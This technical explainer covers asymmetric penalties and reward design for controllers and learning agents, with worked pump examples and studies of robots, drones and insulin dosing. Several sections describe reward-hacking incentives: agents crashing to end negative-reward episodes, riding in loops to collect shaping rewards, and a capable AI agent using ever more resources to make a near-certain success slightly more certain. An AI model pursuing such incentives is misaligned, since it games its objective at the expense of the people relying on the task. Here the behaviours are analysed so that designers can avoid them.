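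On a bell curve, a quarter of outcomes lie more than 0.674 standard deviations below the average. The pump should therefore aim for 102.7 litres, which is 0.674 × 4 = 2.7 litres above the target. This lowers the expected penalty from 6.4 points to 5.1.

With a weight of w⁻ on undershoot and w⁺ on overshoot, the rule becomes

p = w⁺/(w⁻ + w⁺).

Operations researchers call it the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who has to buy copies before knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses a sale for each copy they are short, and any unsold copy is worthless the next day. The economist Francis Edgeworth studied the same problem in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold to cover withdrawals.

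The aim point depends on the ratio of the weights, so multiplying both by ten leaves it at 102.7 litres but makes missing the target count for more relative to the reward's other terms. The ratio can be approximate. Weights of 2 and 1 would put the aim point at 101.7 litres, and weights of 5 and 1 at 103.9. If the true ratio is 3 to 1, using either of these aim points raises the expected penalty by only 3 or 4 per cent, while ignoring the asymmetry and aiming at 100 raises it by about a quarter.

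The aim point also depends on the shape of the penalty. If the same weights of 3 and 1 multiply the squared error instead of the absolute error, the aim point is about 101.7 litres. Switching from absolute to squared errors while keeping the weights therefore moves the average fill by about a litre.

Cressie applies the newsvendor rule to floods. After rivers flooded towns in eastern Australia in February 2022, the head of the Insurance Council of Australia said that typically only 3 per cent of the money spent on such disasters goes on prevention, and 97 per cent on cleaning up. Cressie therefore suggests that forecasters could predict the height that a river's peak has only a 3 per cent chance of exceeding, to help authorities decide whether to evacuate. This calibration is rough because the rule uses the cost of one more unit of error on each side, whereas the split between prevention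 and clean-up partly reflects how little governments chose to spend in advance. For the pump, weights of 97 and 3 would put the aim point at 107.5 litres.

### Why a shortfall penalty invites an ever larger margin

A shortfall penalty sets w⁺ to zero, and the newsvendor rule then gives p = 0. The tail of a bell curve never reaches zero, so the pump has no finite aim point. At 3 points per missing litre, the expected penalty is 4.8 points with an average fill of 100 litres, 1.0 at 104, 0.1 at 108 and 0.005 at 112. Each further litre lowers the expected penalty by less than the one before, but always lowers it. The tank may impose a limit, or training may stop raising the average once the improvement is too small to detect, but the penalty itself provides no stopping point. The capped reward has the same shape and therefore the same flaw. A capable AI agent could respond to either by using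 more and more resources to make an already likely success slightly more certain.

Even a small cost for each litre poured restores an aim point. Suppose the reward deducts 0.03 points per litre. Raising the average by a litre then always costs 0.03 points and saves 3 points with probability p, so the controller should stop when

3p = 0.03, or p = 0.01.

That puts the aim point at about 109.3 litres. With a bell curve, the aim point depends little on the exact cost. It is 112.4 litres at a tenth of the cost and 105.1 litres at ten times the cost.

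The shape of the noise distribution can matter far more. If a designer knows only that the standard deviation is 4 litres, guaranteeing that no more than one fill in a hundred falls short takes a margin of almost 40 litres, because some very lopsided distributions have the same standard deviation as the bell curve but much deeper shortfalls. The standard deviation mainly describes ordinary misses, so the designer should measure how often large ones occur before relying on an aim point far from the target.

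### An exponential penalty on one side

Straight-line slopes charge the same for the twentieth missing litre as for the first. If small misses hardly matter but a large shortfall would be disastrous, the linear-exponential, or LINEX, loss may fit better. Cressie traces it to Varian in 1975 and Zellner in 1986. For an error e = y − 100, it is

exp(ae) − ae − 1.

When a is negative, the penalty grows exponentially as the fill falls further below the target and almost linearly as it rises further above. With a = −0.25, the penalties for being 1 litre short and 1 litre over are nearly equal, at 0.034 and 0.029 points. For a 10-litre miss they are 8.7 and 1.6, and for a 20-litre miss they are 142 and 4.

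If the fills follow a bell curve with bias b, the average of exp(ae) is exp(ab + a²σ²/2). The expected loss is then

exp(ab + a²σ²/2) − ab − 1.

Its slope with respect to b is a[exp(ab + a²σ²/2) − 1], which is zero when ab + a²σ²/2 = 0. The best bias is therefore

b = −aσ²/2.

For a = −0.25 and a variance of 16, b is 2 and the aim point is 102 litres.

The margin grows with the variance, whereas under the newsvendor rule it grows with the standard deviation. The table shows the aim point for the pump as it is and for a worn pump with twice the standard deviation.

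| Penalty | Aim point, σ = 4 litres | Aim point, σ = 8 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, absolute or squared | 100 | 100 |
| Squared error, weights 3 and 1 | 101.7 | 103.5 |
| LINEX, a = −0.25 | 102 | 108 |
| Absolute error, weights 3 and 1 | 102.7 | 105.4 |
| Shortfall penalty of 3, plus 0.03 per litre poured | 109.3 | 118.6 |
| Shortfall penalty alone | None | None |

Choosing *a* is harder than choosing two slopes. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) describes three methods from earlier work: asking experts, searching over a grid of values and fixing a reasonable value in advance. None of them specifies what value to choose for a new purpose.

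Cressie offers a rough method for flood forecasts, again starting from the 97 per cent figure. On a bell curve, that percentage corresponds to 1.88 standard deviations above the average. He sets the LINEX margin equal to this distance, which gives a = −3.76/σ. For the pump, a would be −0.94 and the aim point 107.5 litres, the same as under the newsvendor rule with weights of 97 and 3. The two rules agree only at the standard deviation used to calculate a. If the pump wore out and σ doubled to 8 litres, the same a would give a margin of about 30 litres.

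A more stable method is to ask how much worse a 10-litre shortfall is than a 10-litre surplus. If the shortfall is about five and a half times as bad, a should be −0.25. The designer can then multiply the whole penalty by a constant to give it the right size at 10 litres, as in Taguchi's rule.

Cressie points out that the LINEX loss is smooth everywhere, which helps optimisation methods that rely on slopes. But its steep side can penalise large errors too heavily. With a = −0.25, a single fill 40 litres short incurs a penalty of about 22,000 points, as much as 2,500 fills that are each 10 litres short. A designer who does not think the larger shortfall is that much worse should limit the penalty at large errors or use another shape.

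### Symmetric on one scale, asymmetric on another

Whether two errors are equal depends on the scale. If the target is 100 litres, fills of 50 and 150 are equally far from it in litres, while fills of 50 and 200 are equally far from it in ratio, since one is half the target and the other is twice it. Cressie suggests that a ratio may suit quantities that are always positive. A squared penalty on the logarithm of the fill would be the same for 50 and 200 litres, so it is symmetric in ratios but steeper below the target in litres.

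Blood glucose is an established example. A reading of 50 mg/dL is dangerously low, yet it is only 50 below 100, while a high reading can easily be 200 above it. On the raw scale, high readings therefore dominate any average of squared errors. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, advises against using the standard deviation of glucose readings for this reason, and describes a function that first stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end:

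f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381].

Here G is the reading in mg/dL and ln is the natural logarithm. The risk score is then

r(G) = 10 × f(G)².

The risk score is zero near 112.5 mg/dL and reaches about 100 at both ends of the range, 20 and 600 mg/dL. It is symmetric in f but asymmetric in G. At 70 mg/dL, f is −0.881 and the score is 7.8. At 180 mg/dL, f is 0.879 and the score is 7.7. The scores are almost equal, although 70 is 42.5 below the zero point and 180 is 67.5 above it. An ordinary squared penalty centred on 112.5 would be two and a half times as large at 180 as at 70.

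*10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* also treats 70 and 180 mg/dL as equivalent, but this results from how researchers fitted the scale. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* refitted the function to a desired range of 70 to 140 mg/dL to study low blood sugar after weight-loss surgery. In the refitted version, 70 and 140 carry equal risk, and the zero-risk value falls to about 96. Kovatchev notes that the zero-risk value of 112.5 is for people with diabetes, since a healthy person's fasting level would be below 100.

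The Magni risk function, which appears alongside Kovatchev's in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, also squares a transformed reading, but its different constants put its zero point near 139 mg/dL.

| Glucose reading, mg/dL | Kovatchev's risk score | Magni risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
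| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 |

A controller that minimised the Magni score would keep glucose higher than one that minimised Kovatchev's, although both formulas are symmetric on their own scales. Choosing a scale therefore involves the same judgement about harm as choosing slopes, but the judgement is harder to see. Kovatchev reports that an index averaging the risk of low readings on his scale typically accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in significant hypoglycaemia over the following three to six months. This supports using the index to predict danger, but it does not establish that readings of 70 and 180 do equal harm. A designer should test a proposed scale by choosing several pairs of readings with equal scores and asking a specialist whether the two readings in each pair are equally bad.

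A change of scale can also turn an open-ended objective into a penalty. When more of a quantity y is always better, Taguchi's method sets a target of zero for its reciprocal, so the loss is k/y², where k is a constant. Maghsoodloo and colleagues use this to compare cables from two suppliers. The customer accepts cables that break at 1,400 pounds per square inch or more, and a cable that breaks at exactly that limit causes a loss of $5,000. All the sampled cables reach the limit, but the average loss is $3,855 for one supplier and $2,701 for the other. Doubling a cable's strength cuts its loss to a quarter, so extra strength always reduces the loss, but by less and less. This suits cables better than the pump, because the pump's customer gains nothing from a double order.

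### When a tolerance band is better than a point

According to teaching notes from West Virginia University, conventional quality control penalises only products outside their specification limits, whereas Taguchi put being on target above staying within the limits. Under a pass-or-fail limit, resistors of 5.099 and 5.101 ohms are treated differently, with one passing and the other failing, although they are practically identical. Taguchi's formula assigns them losses of 29 and 31 cents. A tolerance band that penalises only the part of an error beyond its edge also avoids this jump, so the objection to sharp limits does not apply to all tolerance bands.

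A band is better than a point if errors inside it do no harm or if correcting them costs more than leaving them alone. The second case has a simple formula. Suppose the supplier can correct a fill before delivery at a cost of B points. Correcting it is worthwhile only if the squared penalty exceeds B, which happens beyond a distance of

δ = Δ√(B/A).

With Δ = 10 litres, A = 50 and B = 2, δ is 2 litres. A 2-litre miss loses 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, the same as a correction. *Off-Line Quality Control, Parameter Design and The Taguchi Method* uses this formula to set a manufacturer's tolerance, which is tighter than the customer's.

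If another part of the reward already penalizes correcting an error, the designer doesn't need a band as well, because the agent will weigh the two penalties and leave small errors alone.

A band does not control where the output settles inside it. If the pump could deliver any amount exactly and each litre reduced its reward, a band of 95 to 105 litres would lead it to deliver 95 every time. Noise reduces this effect, because a pump that averages 95 litres will often fall below the band. If the designer only counts how often the output stays inside the band, the count also doesn't show whether the misses were too high or too low. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* makes this point about the time patients spend between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and also reports separate risk scores for low and high readings.

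Another reason to leave small errors alone is that they may be due to chance. The Deming Institute describes an experiment by the American quality expert W. Edwards Deming, in which a person drops marbles through a funnel onto a target. Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes one of Deming's rules, under which the person moves the funnel after each drop by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction. This makes the results worse. If a fill is 4 litres short by chance, raising the setting by 4 makes the next fill too large on average. Each new error then equals the new chance variation minus the previous one, so the variance doubles. For the pump, the variance would rise from 16 to 32 and the expected squared penalty from 8 points to 16.

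This holds only if the process is stable and each error is independent of the last. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that these conditions are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control to a target has worked very well for decades. If the pump drifts as it wears, the last error helps predict the next, and ignoring it would let the drift continue. A designer should check past errors for drift before setting a controller to ignore small ones.

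A reward can also combine a point with a band. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *PICTS*, trained a controller for a microscope that scans a surface with a sharp probe on a flexible lever. The controller is meant to hold the lever's bend at a setpoint. Pressing too hard can bend the lever until it breaks, and pulling back too far loses contact with the surface. The reward penalises squared error throughout, adds a penalty for overshoot only after the error passes a threshold, and separately discourages loss of contact. The trained controller's average errors were 26 to 90 per cent lower than those of a commercial controller with fixed settings. The experiment did not test the reward's terms one by one, so the threshold's contribution cannot be determined from these results.

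### How measurement error sets the width

Variation in the pump's output and error in its meter need different treatment. When the output varies, customers actually receive too much or too little, and penalising those misses encourages a steadier pump. Meter error, however, may lead the designer to penalise misses that never happened.

Suppose the meter's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 litres. For a perfect fill of 100 litres, the meter will then read between 97.1 and 102.9 about 95 per cent of the time. If the band is there only to allow for meter error, a width of 2.9 litres on each side would spare those fills a penalty.

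If true errors of up to 5 litres are harmless, the designer can move the edge of the band in either direction, depending on which mistake is worse:

- **Penalising a harmless fill is worse.** The designer should widen the band to about 7.5 litres each way. A fill that is exactly 5 litres out will then receive a penalty only about 5 per cent of the time.
- **Missing a harmful fill is worse.** The designer should narrow the band to about 2.5 litres each way. A fill that is exactly 5 litres out will then receive a penalty about 95 per cent of the time, but so will some harmless fills.

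Both adjustments are 1.645 times the meter's standard deviation, or about 2.5 litres. The designer can apply them separately to each side of the target. A glucose controller might have a narrower margin on the low side than on the high side, because missing a dangerously low reading is worse. Averaging four independent readings halves the standard deviation and therefore the adjustment.

An agent that learns from many fills may not need a band for measurement error. Under the squared penalty, independent meter errors with an average of zero add k × 1.5² = 1.1 points to the expected loss wherever the pump aims, so they make learning noisier but leave the aim point at 100. A band is more useful if a single reading triggers a correction or a payment, because the error in that reading isn't averaged out. If the meter always reads 2 litres too high, the pump would settle 2 litres below its intended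 average. Recalibrating the meter would fix this, but adding a band would not.

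## Writing the penalty into the reward of a learning controller

The pump receives one reward per fill, so its score depends only on where the fill ends. Most learning controllers receive a reward at every time step, often many times a second, and are trained on the sum. Their score therefore depends on the path to the target as well as the final error. A penalty that gives the right aim point for a single fill can leave such a controller off target, or even teach it to crash.

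Training usually discounts later rewards too. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, a reward counts 3 per cent less for each step it is delayed. A penalty of c at every step then adds up to at most c/(1 − γ), or about 33c, however long the controller runs.

### Squared or absolute error

In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška (2014) trained a controller to swing a small motorised arm from hanging down to horizontal and hold it there. The controller set the motor's voltage 50 times a second in trials lasting 2 seconds. At each step, the reward deducted 5 times the squared error in the arm's angle (in radians) and 0.1 times its squared speed. The controller soon learned to move the arm quickly towards the horizontal, but the arm came to rest some way from it.

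The error that remains is called the steady-state error. It surprised the researchers because they had not penalized voltage. Holding the arm level takes a constant voltage, so letting the arm sag would have reduced a voltage penalty. They repeated the training with the absolute values of the angle error and speed, and again with the square roots of those values, running 50 experiments for each.

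| Penalty | Mean steady-state error | Share of total penalty from roughly the first 10 of 100 steps | Rise time of the learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.142 radians (8.1°) | Over 90% | 20 seconds |
| Absolute | 0.045 radians (2.6°) | About 60% | 60 seconds |
| Square root | 0.249 radians (14.3°) | About 40% | None given, as learning was unstable |

Engel and Babuška attribute the lasting error to squaring, which amplifies large errors, and discounting, which shrinks later ones. Suppose the arm could avoid one step at 10 radians per second by braking early, but would then stay 0.14 radians off target permanently. With their weights, the squared penalty for the fast step is 0.1 × 10² = 10 points. The penalty for the lasting error is 5 × 0.14² = 0.098 points a step, which adds up to only 3.3 points at a discount factor of 0.97, so braking early is better. With the absolute penalty,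 the totals are 1 point for the fast step and 23 for the lasting error, so the arm should not brake early.

Without discounting, the lasting error would outweigh any early reduction in penalty if the trial were long enough, but with discounting it may never do so. The designer could change the weights instead of the shape, but Engel and Babuška found no way to set the weights correctly in advance, and too low a weight on speed slowed the learning.

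Squaring the error causes a related problem even for a pump that can deliver any amount exactly. The squared penalty has zero slope at the target, so any competing penalty on the amount delivered shifts the best fill a little. If the reward deducts (y − 100)² and also 0.4 points per litre delivered, the best fill is 99.8 litres. With an absolute penalty of 1 point per litre of error, the best fill stays at 100 litres, but it drops to zero once the competing penalty exceeds 1 point per litre.

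The square-root results show that a steeper slope near the target isn't always better. Some of those runs ended with a negligible error and others oscillated, and the experiments didn't establish why. The absolute penalty was the best of the three here but had a slower start. This evidence comes from one arm and one learning algorithm.

A designer can also combine penalty shapes. Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, penalise both the squared and the absolute error, with a limit on each so that large errors cannot dominate. Once the size of the error e is below 0.05, they add a bonus of 0.1/(|e| + 0.05). The bonus rises from 1 at the edge of that range to 2 at the target, so reducing even a small error still clearly increases the reward.

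### Bell-shaped rewards for walking robots

Walking robots often learn to follow a commanded speed from a reward of the form

exp(−e²/w),

where e is the difference between the actual and commanded speed and w sets the width of the bell. The reward is 1 at the command and falls towards zero on both sides, so it is symmetric. *Visual CPG-RL* (2022) uses a width of 0.25 for a four-legged robot, and so does a velocity-tracking baseline in *APEX* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that climb onto high platforms.

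| Speed error, m/s | Reward at width 0.25 | Gain from cutting the error by 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| 0.25 | 0.779 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000004 |

A robot that stands still when told to walk at 2 m/s earns almost no extra reward by starting to move. Chance variation in its other rewards will hide such a small improvement, leaving little signal for training. The *APEX* baseline commands only 0.5 to 1 m/s, so even a stationary robot is close enough to the target speed that starting to move noticeably raises its reward.

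Close to the target, the bell is nearly the same as 1 − e²/w, a squared penalty with a weight of 1/w. In practice, controllers still seem to track better with the bell than with a squared penalty. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), a legged robot called Raibo followed its commands less closely with a squared penalty than with a bell. The difference disappeared when the researchers put the bell into their method and adjusted its coefficients, and torque use was similar. They attribute the better tracking to the bell's steeper slope near zero, but the shape alone can't explain a steeper slope, because exp(−e²) and −e² curve equally at zero. A likelier advantage is that the penalty can never exceed the bell's height, so a designer can give it a large weight without letting big errors outweigh the rest of the reward.

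A wider bell would reach a distant robot but would barely distinguish a small error from none. The remedy in Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, is to add two bells together. They trained a simulated 33-gram drone with four rotors to fly to a point and hover. For a horizontal distance of d metres from that point, the position part of their baseline reward is proportional to

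0.6 exp(−0.5d²) + 0.4 exp(−20d²).

| Distance, metres | Wide bell alone | Narrow bell alone | Both, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.007 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.61 | Under 0.00000001 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.14 | Practically 0 | 0.08 |

The wide bell still has a slope at 2 metres. The combined reward rises by 0.076 over the last 10 centimetres, about fifteen times as much as it would with the wide bell alone.

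Lagos Suarez and colleagues tested this baseline, a faster version and a slower one in 100 simulated flights each. All three settled with steady-state errors within 2 per cent. At least three-quarters of the flights had no overshoot in position, meaning they did not pass the target on the way to settling. The bells are symmetric, so they gave the same reward for equal errors on either side of the target. A reward for low speed and a rule that ended any training flight that went too fast probably did more to prevent overshoot.

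The study has no single-bell version for comparison, so its results don't isolate the benefit of the second bell. In the faster and slower versions, the wider of the two bells is exp(−4d²), the same curve as in the table for walking robots, and it is practically flat at 2 metres. Both drones still reached the target from starting points up to 2 metres away in each horizontal direction, so something else in the training must have helped them across the flat region.

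*A Walk in the Park* (2022) uses a tolerance band around a robot's commanded speed. The robot gets a constant reward within the band. Outside it, the reward falls linearly to zero and stays there.

Another way to help a distant robot is to add a straight-line term. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) adds the product of the desired and actual velocities to a bell. For a robot commanded to drive straight ahead at 1 m/s, the sum is

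exp(−2(v − 1)²) + v,

where v is its speed. The second term rewards acceleration from any distance, but it doesn't stop at the command. The sum peaks at about 1.3 m/s, dips, and then overtakes its earlier peak at about 2 m/s. Taken alone, this formula has no best speed, much like the pump's penalty after somebody adds a large enough bonus for each litre sold. Motor limits and other penalties may well keep the robot near its command. Capping the second term at the commanded speed would keep the slope below the command and put the peak exactly on it.

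### Capping the reward at the commanded speed

Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, use the cap without any bell. Their four-legged robot earns

min(speed towards the next waypoint, commanded speed).

This is the capped reward from the pump example, applied to speed. Unlike a bell-shaped reward, it rewards a small increase in speed equally whether the robot is stationary or just below the commanded speed. If the command is 1 m/s, a robot running at 2 m/s scores the full 1 point, whereas a bell of width 0.25 would give it 0.018.

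A robot needs this latitude to jump, because it has to build up momentum before a wide gap and a bell-shaped reward would penalise it for doing so. Cheng and colleagues instead stress freedom of direction, since the robot must approach a tilted ramp at a particular angle and then turn at once, which no human operator could command accurately. Their reward therefore measures speed towards a waypoint and does not prescribe the body's heading. The robot jumped onto a box 0.5 metres high and across a gap of 0.8 metres, about twice its own length.

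With the cap, any penalty for excess speed or other hazards must come from the rest of the reward. To save energy, the robots tended to step close to the edges of obstacles. This was risky on real hardware, so Cheng and colleagues added a separate penalty for feet landing within 5 centimetres of an edge.

A bell-shaped reward suits a robot that must keep pace with a person or a conveyor belt, because running ahead is as much a failure as lagging behind. A capped reward suits a robot whose commanded speed is a minimum. When speeds are noisy, though, the capped reward encourages the robot to keep a safety margin above that minimum, as the shortfall penalty does for the pump. The velocity experiments described below, in the discussion of learned multipliers, measured such a margin.

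### When crashing pays better than carrying on

As in the motor example, a penalty at every step can make a shorter run score higher, even if ending it early carries its own penalty. A robot that loses 1 point a step and has 100 steps left scores higher if it crashes immediately and loses 50 points. This is still true with a discount factor of 0.99, because the remaining penalties add up to about 63 points.

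The incentive to crash comes from the sign of the reward, not from whether the penalty is one-sided or symmetric. If the robot runs 1 m/s below its commanded speed, a shortfall penalty and a symmetric absolute penalty both subtract 1 point per step, so they make crashing equally attractive. The bell-shaped reward is also two-sided, but it doesn't have this effect because every step adds a positive amount, and a crash loses whatever the later steps would have added.

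Two changes to the reward can keep the agent from preferring a crash to carrying on. The first is to make the crash penalty larger than the total discounted penalty the agent could receive by carrying on. If c is the largest penalty for a single step, a crash penalty above c/(1 − γ) is enough. The second is to add a constant to each step's reward, as Traue and colleagues do for motors, large enough that carrying on has a positive return.

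Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used both. Their controller doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and its reward is the negative of the Magni risk score. An episode ends if glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or exceeds 1,000. Since every step adds a negative reward, the highest-scoring policy would have been to push the patient's glucose out of that range as fast as possible.

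When Fox and colleagues trained a controller from scratch, they subtracted 100,000 points for ending an episode this way. That is large enough by the rule above, because the worst score inside the permitted range is about 360, at 10 mg/dL, and at their discount factor of 0.99, holding a patient there forever would add up to only about 36,000. On six of the simulated patients, the penalty reduced catastrophic failures, defined as ten-day runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent of test runs.

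They chose the second repair when adapting a trained controller to a new patient. They dropped the crash penalty, which had made total rewards erratic, and added 100 to the reward at every step. This makes the reward positive whenever glucose is between about 33 and 620 mg/dL. The reward is still negative outside that range, so the constant doesn't remove the incentive everywhere, but these controllers were already stable when the adaptation began.

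The researchers had also tried rewarding time within a range and closeness to a target. The risk score worked best and led to less hypoglycaemia, which fits its steeper penalty for low readings. So the asymmetry affected whether glucose missed the target high or low, and the crash penalty addressed early termination.

Positive rewards can cause the opposite problem. If an episode ends when the agent finishes its task, and every step near the goal earns a point, the agent scores higher by staying near the goal than by reaching it. The designer then needs to add a bonus for finishing that exceeds what the agent could earn by waiting.

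Some episodes end only because the training programme has a time limit. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) reset their simulated robots after a fall or after 20 seconds. The robots couldn't observe the elapsed time, so the component that predicts future reward couldn't anticipate a time-out. Rudin and colleagues therefore added the reward the robot could have expected from continuing when a run reached its time limit, but added nothing after a fall. Without this distinction, an agent would treat a time-out as losing future rewards if they were positive, or avoiding them if they were negative.

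### Rewards for progress towards the target

A robot far from its target may wander for a long time before it receives any useful reward. Designers often add a reward for each step in the right direction, a practice known as reward shaping. If the robot gains 1 point for each metre of approach and loses nothing for retreating, it can move 5 metres forwards and 5 metres back, gain 5 points, and repeat. The same flaw appeared in work by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), where an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) cites that work as an example of the harm that early attempts at shaping did.

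Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give such help without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the pump, Φ could be the negative of the distance from 100 litres. The controller earns points for moving closer to the target and loses them for moving away, so it gains nothing by moving away and coming back. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), where T is the number of steps. If the designer sets the potential to zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(first state) is left, which no action can change.

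Suppose an empty pump fills in steps of 10 litres and there is no discounting.

| Run | Shaping reward up to 100 litres | From 100 to 110 litres | When the episode ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 100 litres | +100 | – | 0 | 100 |
| Stops at 110 litres | +100 | −10 | +10 | 100 |

The second run loses 10 points as it passes the target and gets them back at the end. With discounting, an agent that never stops also gets the 10 points back, but gradually. If it stays 10 litres over forever at a discount factor of 0.99, it receives −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 points at each step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is 10.

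Potential-based shaping therefore cannot add a penalty for overshoot that the task lacks. If the task's own reward is capped at 100 litres, fills of 100 and 110 remain equally good after shaping. Shaping can still speed up learning by acting as a better first guess, which experience can later correct. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potential.

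Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless it only multiplies the whole reward by a positive number. A designer can therefore change which policy is best by accident. If overshoot does real harm, the designer wants that change and should put the penalty in the task's own reward.

A student's spacecraft project shows how easily the two purposes get mixed up. According to BASIS Independent's *Week 5* (2026), the first reward favored any increase in the size of the orbit, so going past the target orbit carried no penalty. The student replaced it with the change in a potential that peaks at the target, citing the theorem of Ng and colleagues as assurance that this leaves the best policy unchanged. But the new term has no discount factor and no final term to cancel the accumulated reward, so over an episode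 it rewards ending close to the target orbit and penalizes overshooting. The change probably helped because it does not meet the theorem's conditions, but the student revised several other terms at the same time, so the results can't confirm this.

Ma and Zhang use another term that changes the task. It penalises the controller whenever the squared error grows and is zero when the error shrinks. Moving away from the target and back is therefore always penalised, so the controller cannot gain reward by looping. The term also penalises useful detours, such as backing away from an obstacle to get round it.

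### Letting training set the weight

In all these rewards, the designer picks the weights by hand, and the right weight depends on the robot, the terrain and the target. Many requirements are easier to write as constraints, such as "walk at 0.5 m/s or more, and use as little power as possible". In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) let the training procedure find the weight that satisfies such a requirement.

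For a robot with speed v, the quantity to maximise is

λ(v − 0.5) − power,

where λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The training procedure alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. While the robot is too slow, λ rises and speed becomes more valuable. Once the robot exceeds 0.5 m/s, λ falls and saving power matters more. If each adjustment equals the current shortfall, an average speed of 0.3 raises λ by 0.2 and an average speed of 0.6 lowers it by 0.1.

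With λ fixed, this formula rewards extra speed without limit, unlike the capped reward. Only the later decrease in λ brings the robot back towards the target.

For an "at least" requirement, λ cannot go below zero, so if the robot meets the requirement comfortably, λ falls to zero and the requirement has no further effect. An "exactly" requirement lets λ take either sign. If the robot is too fast, λ eventually becomes negative, and each extra unit of speed then subtracts points. Equivalently, the designer can impose "at least" and "at most" together, each with its own multiplier, much as goal programming splits an error into two deviations.

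These versions often lead to the same speed. When running faster takes more power and the reward penalizes power use, the robot slows to the minimum, so "at least 0.5" ends up close to "exactly 0.5". The two versions lead to different speeds if something else in the reward favours speed, such as a bonus for arriving early, because only the "exactly" version penalizes speeds above 0.5.

A single multiplier controls only the average speed, and a robot that stands still half the time and runs at 1 m/s the other half still averages 0.5 m/s. Bohez and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to choose a different λ for each state. In their comparison, the robot with the single multiplier alternated between moving too slowly and too fast before it settled. With the state-dependent multiplier, it followed the target more closely and used slightly less power.

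Multipliers can also destabilise training. An untrained robot fails its requirement, so λ can grow very large before the robot learns to walk. The researchers therefore divided the whole objective by λ + 1. The weights on speed and power then always add up to 1, so a large λ changes only the balance between them.

### Overshoot and power in the velocity experiments

Bohez and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of the Minitaur, a four-legged robot, walking over rough ground. For comparison they trained robots on a capped reward with a fixed charge for power,

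min(v, target) − α × power,

and tried four values of α. Each entry in the table gives the average overshoot in m/s, with a minus sign for undershoot, followed by the power penalty in watts. The averages cover four training runs with 100 test episodes each.

| Target, m/s | α = 0.003 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.0003 | α = 0.0001 | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10; 36 | −0.01; 104 | 0.07; 112 | 0.10; 245 | 0.01; 127 |
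| 0.2 | −0.20; 46 | −0.01; 210 | 0.15; 207 | 0.23; 400 | 0.03; 107 |
| 0.3 | −0.30; 50 | 0.06; 155 | 0.16; 213 | 0.24; 430 | 0.04; 90 |
| 0.4 | −0.40; 54 | 0.06; 196 | 0.11; 306 | 0.32; 628 | 0.05; 133 |
| 0.5 | −0.50; 61 | 0.13; 251 | 0.13; 333 | 0.26; 808 | 0.05; 143 |

The robots stood still under the highest power penalty and exceeded every target under the two lowest, even though the capped reward gave no credit for the excess. Bohez and colleagues explain that a margin makes the speed less likely to drop briefly below the target. The pump also exceeds its target under a shortfall penalty combined with a small penalty per litre, and here too the margin generally grew as the per-litre penalty fell.

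Without the cap, the robots' objective was open-ended. They still didn't move under the highest penalty on power use, but under the other three penalties they ran the whole course at about 1.25 m/s.

The learned multiplier kept overshoot to 0.05 m/s or less at all five targets. At targets of 0.2 m/s and above, it also used much less power than any fixed weight that got the robot moving. At 0.1 m/s, a fixed α of 0.001 used less power (104 watts, compared with 127 for the learned multiplier) and fell short of the target by as much as the learned multiplier exceeded it. A designer with one known target and time to search might therefore do as well with a fixed weight.

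A good fixed penalty is harder to find when the target changes. The researchers also trained robots to accept any target from 0 to 0.5 m/s. Among the fixed penalties, an α of 0.0003 came closest at 0.5 m/s, overshooting by 0.01 m/s, but it overshot by 0.21 m/s at targets of 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The learned multiplier overshot by no more than 0.05 m/s at any target. At 0.5 m/s, the robot trained with it used 361 watts, compared with 594 with that fixed penalty and 143 for a robot trained on that speed alone.

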